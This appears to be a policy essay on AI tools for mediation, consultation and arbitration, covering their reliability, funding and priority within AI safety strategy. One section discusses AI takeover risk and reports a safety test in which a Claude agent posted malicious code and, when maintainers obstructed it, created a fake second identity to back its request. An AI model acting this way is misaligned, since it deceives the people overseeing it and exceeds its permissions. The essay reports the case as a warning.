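If a housing office uses a system with 98% accuracy to decide 10,000 applications, the system gets 200 of them wrong. The accuracy rate doesn't show who those 200 applicants are, how much the mistakes hurt them, or whether an appeal would help.

A tool that makes mistakes on 200 of 10,000 applicants has an error rate of 2%. If 500 of the applicants write in a second language and 150 of the mistakes fall on them, the error rate is 30% for that group and about 0.5% for everyone else. The overall rate is also 2% whether the mistakes delay 200 parking permits or make 200 families homeless. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging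 would hide rare disasters.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency separately from accuracy. If a system succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Two systems can both be 50% accurate, but one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, while one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others scores 1. An applicant might get a different answer from the first system by applying again, whereas with the second the office can at least learn which kinds of application to give to a person.

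*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. From the six tries, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Small gaps between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

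Models' error rates in everyday use are probably lower, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human raters also made mistakes, solving 90.8% of the original questions, and the study did not test whether they could do so repeatedly.

For a public office, the pattern of mistakes matters as much as the rate. If mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. The top five models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, got 97.8% right on one try and 97.9% right at least once in four tries, so asking it again would correct almost none of its mistakes.

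Suppose the housing office tries to reduce its 200 mistakes by running the system three times on each application and taking the majority answer. The result depends on where the mistakes come from:

| Source of the 200 mistakes | Mistakes left after three runs |
|---|---|
| Bad luck that could affect any application | About 12 |
| Half bad luck, half applications the system always gets wrong | About 103 |
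| Applications the system always gets wrong | 200 |

An applicant who appeals from one company's model to another's could lose twice for the same reason. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Some of these shared weaknesses would matter in legal work. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a detail that the researchers had changed. A model could make the same mistake with a contract that has one unusual clause.

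The office should compare how many of the staff's and the system's mistakes remain after appeals, and count them separately by group and by seriousness. Suppose the staff get 5% of applications wrong, which is 500 mistakes, and the system makes 200. If everyone who gets a wrong answer appeals, and a second official corrects 70% of the staff's mistakes, 150 remain. If appeals against the system go to another copy of it, all 200 of its mistakes may remain.

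A system could also reduce mistakes by passing doubtful cases to a person, if it expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models did this on questions they got right, so an office can't yet tell whether these responses would help it find mistakes.

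### How the tools do

In the table below, "yes" means good evidence that a tool passes at the stakes in the last column, and "partly" means mixed or limited evidence. "No" means the tool has failed or, for real use, that there is no good example. These grades are judgements, and a reasonable person could set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Tool | Reliable | Beats the alternative | Resists gaming | Real use | Accepted | Highest-stakes use now |
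|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediation | Partly | Partly | No | No | Untested | Drafting agreements that a small group can reject |
| Large-scale consultation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | National policy advice that a government must adopt or answer |
| Bridging | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Choosing which notes or proposals millions of people see |
| AI-designed rules | Partly | Partly | Untested | No | Partly | Dividing a small trial fund after participants vote for the rule |
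| Delegates and negotiation | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Routine contracts, with limits that separate software enforces |
| Arbitration | Partly | Untested | Untested | Partly | Untested | Draft rulings in document-only disputes, with a person deciding |
| Confidential verification | Untested | Untested | Untested | No | Untested | Trial audits whose findings people check |

No tool passes all five tests. Consultation and bridging have the strongest public record, but neither makes a final decision. A government can refuse what a consultation recommends, and a reader can ignore a Community Note. Consultation gets only "partly" for gaming because an open invitation is easy to flood with fake participants, although a random sample of residents is hard to flood.

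AI mediation has been tested in some of the best experiments but has been used little outside them. Tessler and colleagues suggest the most practical early uses may be in organisations such as neighbourhood associations, school boards and universities. These are sensible starting points because members can reject a draft and will notice if it leaves out something important.

Cities would be harder. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups' statements ten at a time until one is left, which takes 111 statements in total. If each has an independent 2% chance of misrepresenting people, there is only about an 11% chance that none of them do. The design lets residents inspect the statements at every level, so they could catch many of the errors, but only if they have the time and a way to get corrections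 made.

AI arbitrators are difficult to compare fairly with human ones. *Judge AI* (2026) compared GPT with human judges and could not determine which had made the better decisions, because hard cases often have no agreed right answer. It also asks whether a system that reproduced all of a court's past decisions would agree with human judges in unusual new cases. The party-swapping test avoids part of this problem, and researchers can ask the losing side whether it had a fair hearing.

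Acceptance seems to depend on how much the AI decides. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that 79% of lawyers in one survey used language models for research and case analysis. In another survey, 83% of professionals thought it inappropriate for AI to give legal advice, and 96% thought letting it represent clients in court would go too far. But lawyers have an obvious interest in keeping that work. Tenants who can't afford a lawyer might answer differently, as might people who have just lost a case to an AI.

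### Forethought's ranking

In 2026, Forethought ranked six coordination tools roughly by how achievable they are with present technology:

1. Fast facilitation. Language models are good at gathering and condensing what people say, the Habermas Machine has already done a version of this, and facilitation services such as Chord exist.
2. Automated negotiation. People can try it on small matters now, but high-stakes deals need better security and more faithful delegates.
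3. Arbitration. Models can do basic versions of reading a contract, gathering evidence and giving a reasoned ruling, but their judgement may not be good enough when a lot is at stake.
4. Matchmaking between people who want compatible things. This looks technically possible now, and the main obstacle is privacy.
5. Public oversight of institutions. AI can already compare records with public claims fairly well, but checking huge amounts of data without too many false alarms may be out of reach, and wider access to records may require new laws.
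6. Confidential verification. The most useful versions may need very high reliability.

Forethought's list is mainly about what people could build, while the table's grades measure whether an institution should rely on the result, so the two differ in places. Forethought puts facilitation first, but in the table the closely related tool, mediation, ranks behind negotiation on real use. Companies can save money by automating purchases, but few organisations have an equally strong reason to automate a difficult meeting. Forethought doesn't rank bridging or AI-designed rules separately. Verification has the furthest to go in both assessments.

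Forethought's fifth-place ranking seems too low for the simplest kind of public oversight, in which auditors use the tool on records they can already see. Suppose the tool gives an auditor 100 apparent contradictions in a ministry's records, and 70 are false alarms. The auditor loses a few days but finds 30 real problems. If the tool published all 100 automatically, 70 of them would be false accusations. The low ranking makes more sense for a system that monitors institutions continuously.

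80,000 Hours is more cautious, saying that AI tools for better decisions are "not a mature area". Only a handful of projects are building them, it is unclear which work will prove useful, and some of it could do harm. 80,000 Hours adds that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic about having many more people work on these tools. The cautious view fits arbitration and verification well, but consultation and bridging less so, since Taiwan first used Polis in 2015 and Community Notes runs every day on a large social network. However, 80,000 Hours is mainly discussing other coordination tools, such as those for negotiation, verification and controlled sharing of secrets.

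### Have newer models changed the picture?

Reliability is improving, perhaps faster than before. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly, despite large gains in capability. Kelly and colleagues' results for newer models look better. On the measure that requires 16 correct answers, scores rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All four models came out after late July 2026. But Kelly and colleagues used short questions that the models answered without tools, whereas Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks, which leave more room for error.

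Some of the evidence against AI judges is now too old to count for much. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked models 500 questions from cases that had split human judges, repeating each question 20 times. Depending on the model, the winning party changed at least once on 10.6% to 50.4% of the questions. The models included Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which are several generations behind. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and they scored below 40% on legal reasoning. Researchers could cheaply repeat both tests on current models, and the arbitration grades might well rise.

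Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that AI arbitrators will improve more slowly at judging photographs than text. On the stricter measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only questions but 64% to 89% on questions with images. Extra reasoning didn't help much with images. A system may be ready to check Selim's invoice well before it can judge the crack in Nadia's wall.

Better models won't by themselves produce a record of real use, and they may not make a tool harder to game, because the people trying to exploit it will have better models too. Institutions also can't assume that the most expensive model is the most reliable. On the stricter measure, Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% and Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%.

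Settings can matter more than the choice of model. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A supplier could make that change to save money, and the housing office might not notice until appeals arrived. The office's contract should therefore fix the model and its settings, and require the supplier to rerun the office's tests before changing either.

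## Should AI safety strategy give these tools priority?

A tool that isn't ready for binding decisions may still deserve more researchers, because their work could make it ready. But people and money are limited, and alignment needs them too. Two organisations have published estimates of how many people should work on such tools, and the estimates at first seem far apart.

### Thirty per cent, or a few hundred people

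In March 2025, Forethought recommended that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risks (risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) focus on speeding up helpful AI applications. It thought the share could easily exceed half once these applications became important. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours suggested that a few hundred more people should use AI to improve society's decisions.

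Forethought's main reason for giving these tools priority is that AI systems will do a growing share of all important work, so a person who directs that labour may achieve more than one who does the research alone. It also thinks newcomers can contribute to this work more easily than to politics, where many people compete to influence a few decisions. 80,000 Hours agrees that the work could matter a lot, but sees few existing jobs and no well-tested way to have an impact. It therefore wants people who can start their own projects and judge which ones to avoid. It also warns readers that they might do more good on one of its top-priority problems.

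The two recommendations also cover different work. Forethought includes tools for finding out what is true, coordination tools, and tools for specific risks. The last group covers automated alignment research, better protection of AI companies' secrets and early detection of pandemics, so somebody building an AI system to do alignment research counts towards the 30%. 80,000 Hours counts only the first two groups. Even those two groups include more than coordination. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 tools, and only six are the coordination tools that Forethought ranked. Most of the others help people check facts, make forecasts or avoid decisions they would regret.

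The recommendations are close in headcount. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that AI safety had 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them working on technical problems. Forethought's thirty per cent would be 330 of those people, although the whole existential-risk field is larger. If they were divided evenly among Forethought's three groups, 110 would work on coordination tools. If 80,000 Hours wanted 300 people, divided evenly between two groups, the number would be 150. Neither organisation specifies a split. They seem to disagree less about what to do now than about what comes next. Forethought expects the field to keep expanding, while 80,000 Hours wants to see what the first few hundred people achieve.

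### Who pays for the work

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest relevant programme. The programme has £49.8 million for tools that let AI agents deal securely with strangers' agents while respecting their users' preferences, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). Teams could apply for between £100,000 and £3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA planned to launch a public testing ground for such agents in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* now gives early 2027. This money will help negotiation and verification more than courts or public consultations.

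Other grants are much smaller. In 2026, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* typically offered $30,000 to $100,000 for projects that included AI tools for collective deliberation, and favoured work that could show results within one to three years. Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invites proposals for tools that help people with conflicting interests decide and bargain. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports that its PhD fellowship accepted 14 people from 240 applications. Applications rose 35% in a year, so there is no shortage of interested people, though some fellows will study secret coordination among AI agents instead of tools for human institutions.

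Funding can also disappear quickly. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly known as Open Philanthropy, planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, including arbitrators and argument analysers. In February 2026, it announced in its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on pilot projects in 2025. Several projects continued, but a reply on Forethought's newsletter in early 2026 described further rounds as uncertain.

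At $200,000 per person per year, including computing, 300 people would cost $60 million a year. The smaller grants can pay for a prototype but not for a five-year study of whether neighbours keep the agreements that an AI mediator drafted.

### Getting the order right

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. In principle, it can also mean slowing the dangerous ones. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) prefer speeding up the protective ones, partly because this provokes less opposition. A small team can also build a tool without anyone's permission, whereas a slowdown fails if a single determined developer carries on.

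Suppose a dangerous AI system will arrive in 18 months, and a tool that could verify an agreement not to build it will arrive in 20. Work that brings the tool forward by three months makes it arrive before the system. If the tool would otherwise have taken 40 months, the same work still leaves it too late. Nobody knows these dates, so suppose the tool is equally likely to arrive at any point from two years before the system to two years after it. Bringing the tool forward by three months then has a 3 in 48 chance, or about 6%, of changing which arrives first. If the work also brings the system forward by a month, the chance falls to about 4%, and everyone else working on safety loses a month.

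The tool has to be in use by then, which takes longer than inventing it. For example, institutions have barely used the Habermas Machine since its 2024 experiments. This is a better example than the one 80,000 Hours gives, mRNA vaccines, whose underlying technology worked by the mid-2000s but which reached the public only in late 2020. The vaccine example exaggerates the avoidable delay, because nobody could have made a vaccine for a virus that didn't exist yet.

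Forethought suggests shortening such delays by collecting training data, creating good tests, persuading companies to devote computing power to the tool, and removing practical obstacles such as privacy concerns. For an AI mediator, researchers could record real negotiations with everyone's consent and track whether the agreements lasted. Developers could then train the mediator to produce agreements that people keep, rather than statements that people like at the time.

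### Would companies build them anyway?

80,000 Hours accepts that this is partly true. Companies already sell negotiation software because it saves their customers money. A charity that builds a similar product may only do work that a company would have done anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that cheaper automation may soon let anyone copy the product.

But companies can take a year or two to react, and they have little reason to build tools that no customer will pay for. Forethought thinks extra effort might speed up an obviously profitable application by only weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. AI safety money should therefore go to work such as independent tests of whether mediators treat minorities fairly, or systems for verifying agreements between AI developers. Verification systems need special care because they could also help cartels.

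### Could the work speed up dangerous AI?

A useful tool could attract investment to AI or help developers learn to build more capable systems. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider this a small risk for negotiation tools, which are peripheral to core AI progress. The tools might add to AI hype, but they might also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about scale, noting that companies already spend billions on general AI.

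Coefficient Giving gave much the same answer about its own grants. It also tried to define the call so that it wouldn't encourage agentic or deceptive abilities. That is easy enough for a tool that summarises comments, but harder for an AI delegate, which has to plan, persuade and predict how the other side will react. These skills would also help an AI system manipulate people. So the answer holds for most consultation and auditing tools, but a project to train a highly skilled negotiator needs its own assessment.

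### Would they arrive too late?

AI models change so fast that a tool may be obsolete before anyone uses it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of older translation systems, which deep learning replaced. They recommend short projects, or work that stays useful when models change, such as good datasets. For institutions, fairness tests and legal rules about who may see confidential records should also stay useful.

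A related worry is that powerful AI could soon build all these tools itself. Every major AI company plans to use AI to make AI safe, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Wiblin that there may be only about a year between AI automating AI research and the arrival of superintelligence that people can't control. During that year, companies would have to redirect AI labour towards alignment, defence and helping people find compromises. No company had said what share it would redirect.

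By then, AI might program an excellent mediator in a day, but a government would need longer to learn to trust it, buy it and change its procedures. Cotra thinks people should begin early on whatever takes a long time, including government use of AI and public familiarity with ideas such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development. This suggests that people should work on trust, law and purchasing rules now, and leave much of the programming to later AI systems.

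### If there are only three years

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He considers this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published a few days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

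Such short timelines seem to favour alignment. It matters little whether Ivo, Marta and Selim divide a site fairly if AI systems later take it from all of them. Misaligned AI could also corrupt the tools. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's example of a Claude agent in a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code, and when the software's maintainers obstructed it, it created a second identity that posed as a user and supported its request. An agent that did this in a public consultation would be submitting views from neighbours who don't exist.

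But Christiano's own remedy depends on coordination. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to 12 months. If a company slowed down for safety without better security, a rival might steal its methods and race ahead. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admits that few people share his view. He also told Patel that governance is probably not mature enough to detect problems as they begin and respond to them.

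A simple tool might help with this. Employees at both companies could privately sign a statement in favour of a pause, and a trusted organiser would publish it only if, say, 70% at each company had signed, so nobody would have to speak up alone. This needs only ordinary software, not an AI mediator. Checking that both companies had paused would be harder, and would depend mainly on human inspectors because AI ones aren't reliable enough yet. Short timelines therefore make quick agreements between a few developers and governments more valuable, and a ten-year programme to improve citizens' assemblies less so.

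Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) treats the order of events as the main question. In one scenario, AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. In that case, preparing to automate safety research matters most, and a coordinated slowdown may also be worth trying. In another scenario, AI first becomes part of how people find information and make decisions, which makes large-scale coordination possible before the greatest danger arrives. Forethought doubts the wisdom of betting mainly on the first scenario, because today's systems already seem capable of changing a lot and technology rarely advances in huge jumps.

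Events since then look somewhat more like the first scenario. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Courts and councils, however, still use AI cautiously. A strategy that relies on institutions improving first now looks riskier than it did in 2025.

### A model with two probabilities

In a simple model of this choice, a good outcome requires both aligned AI and institutions that adequately handle the remaining conflicts. Let a be the probability that AI is aligned, and g the probability that institutions handle the remaining conflicts adequately if it is. The probability of a good outcome is then a × g.

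If a = 0.7 and g = 0.8, their product is 0.56. Raising a by 0.01 adds 0.008, and raising g by 0.01 adds 0.007. Alignment work does slightly better because alignment is the less likely of the two to succeed.

Suppose institutional work also helps developers agree to slow down, which raises a by 0.003. A 1.5% chance of securing a slowdown that lifts a from 0.7 to 0.9 would have that effect. The total gain from institutional work becomes 0.703 × 0.81 − 0.56, or about 0.0094, which puts it ahead. The table shows the gains for three sets of starting values.

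| a | g | Raise a by 0.01 | Raise g by 0.01 | Raise g by 0.01 and a by 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0080 | 0.0070 | 0.0094 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | 0.0077 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0090 | 0.0105 |

The second row fits someone who fears an AI takeover but trusts governments to manage aligned AI. On that view, alignment work ranks higher even when institutional work helps with a slowdown. The third row is closer to Critch's view, and there institutional work ranks higher by a wide margin.

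Aligned assistants might in turn help institutions, as Christiano expects. With the values in the first row, if alignment work that raises a by 0.01 also raises g by 0.003, it adds about 0.0101 and ranks first again.

The model may also underestimate how well societies with weak institutions would do. Suppose societies with aligned AI but inadequate institutions still have a 50% chance of an acceptable outcome. Raising g by 0.01 then adds only 0.0035, or 0.0062 when the help for a slowdown is included, while raising a by 0.01 adds 0.009. Shah's optimism about ordinary governance would therefore favour alignment.

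The ranking depends mainly on how much the same effort would change each probability, including any effect on the other one. The comparison so far assumes that each kind of work raises its own probability by 0.01, but nobody has measured this. With the original values and no side benefits, institutional work would add 0.021 if the same budget raised g by 0.03, but only 0.0021 if it raised g by 0.003. These differences are much larger than the gap between 0.008 and 0.007.

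The size of each field also matters, because the first hundred people in a field usually pick easier problems than the next hundred. Suppose 1,100 people could work on either alignment or institutions, and each doubling of the alignment workforce adds four times as much to a as each doubling of the institutional workforce adds to g. With a = 0.7, g = 0.8 and no side benefits, the best split puts about 200 people on institutions. Even someone who considers alignment work much more productive could therefore support a group of roughly the size that 80,000 Hours wants. It would take much better evidence that coordination tools work to justify putting more than half of the field on them.

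### Who is suited to the work?

People differ in how much they can change each probability. Moving an alignment researcher to coordination tools leaves a gap that may be hard to fill, but recruiting a political scientist who had no plans to work on alignment does not. A sensible strategy would therefore recruit most of the few hundred people from outside alignment research.

Some alignment researchers are still essential, because a delegate has to represent its user faithfully and a mediator must not flatter whoever is talking to it. Researchers who already study deception or flattery could include delegation and mediation in their tests without changing fields. That would improve the tools and add to knowledge about alignment.

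Social scientists are better placed to find out whether an agreement lasts, whether people try to cheat, and whether the losers accept the result. Civil servants know whether a decision is stuck because of too much paperwork or because nobody wants to make it. A civil servant who gets a ministry to promise a reply to every recommendation may improve a consultation more than a better language model would. 80,000 Hours recommends joining institutions that might benefit from these tools and keeping up with the technology while working there.

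Companies are good at turning prototypes into reliable products, and 80,000 Hours notes that such projects need product managers and operations staff as well as engineers. But a company that sells an arbitrator shouldn't be the only one to test whether it's fair. AI developers could also make Cotra's plan more credible by publishing what share of their AI labour they will redirect to safety and coordination once AI automates AI research, and by letting outsiders check.

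Funders should split the costs according to who benefits. Cities and courts have reasons to pay for better consultations and cheaper arbitration even if AI poses no risk of extinction. AI safety funding would do more if it supported agreements between AI developers, ways to verify those agreements, and independent tests of the tools that governments might rely on in a crisis.
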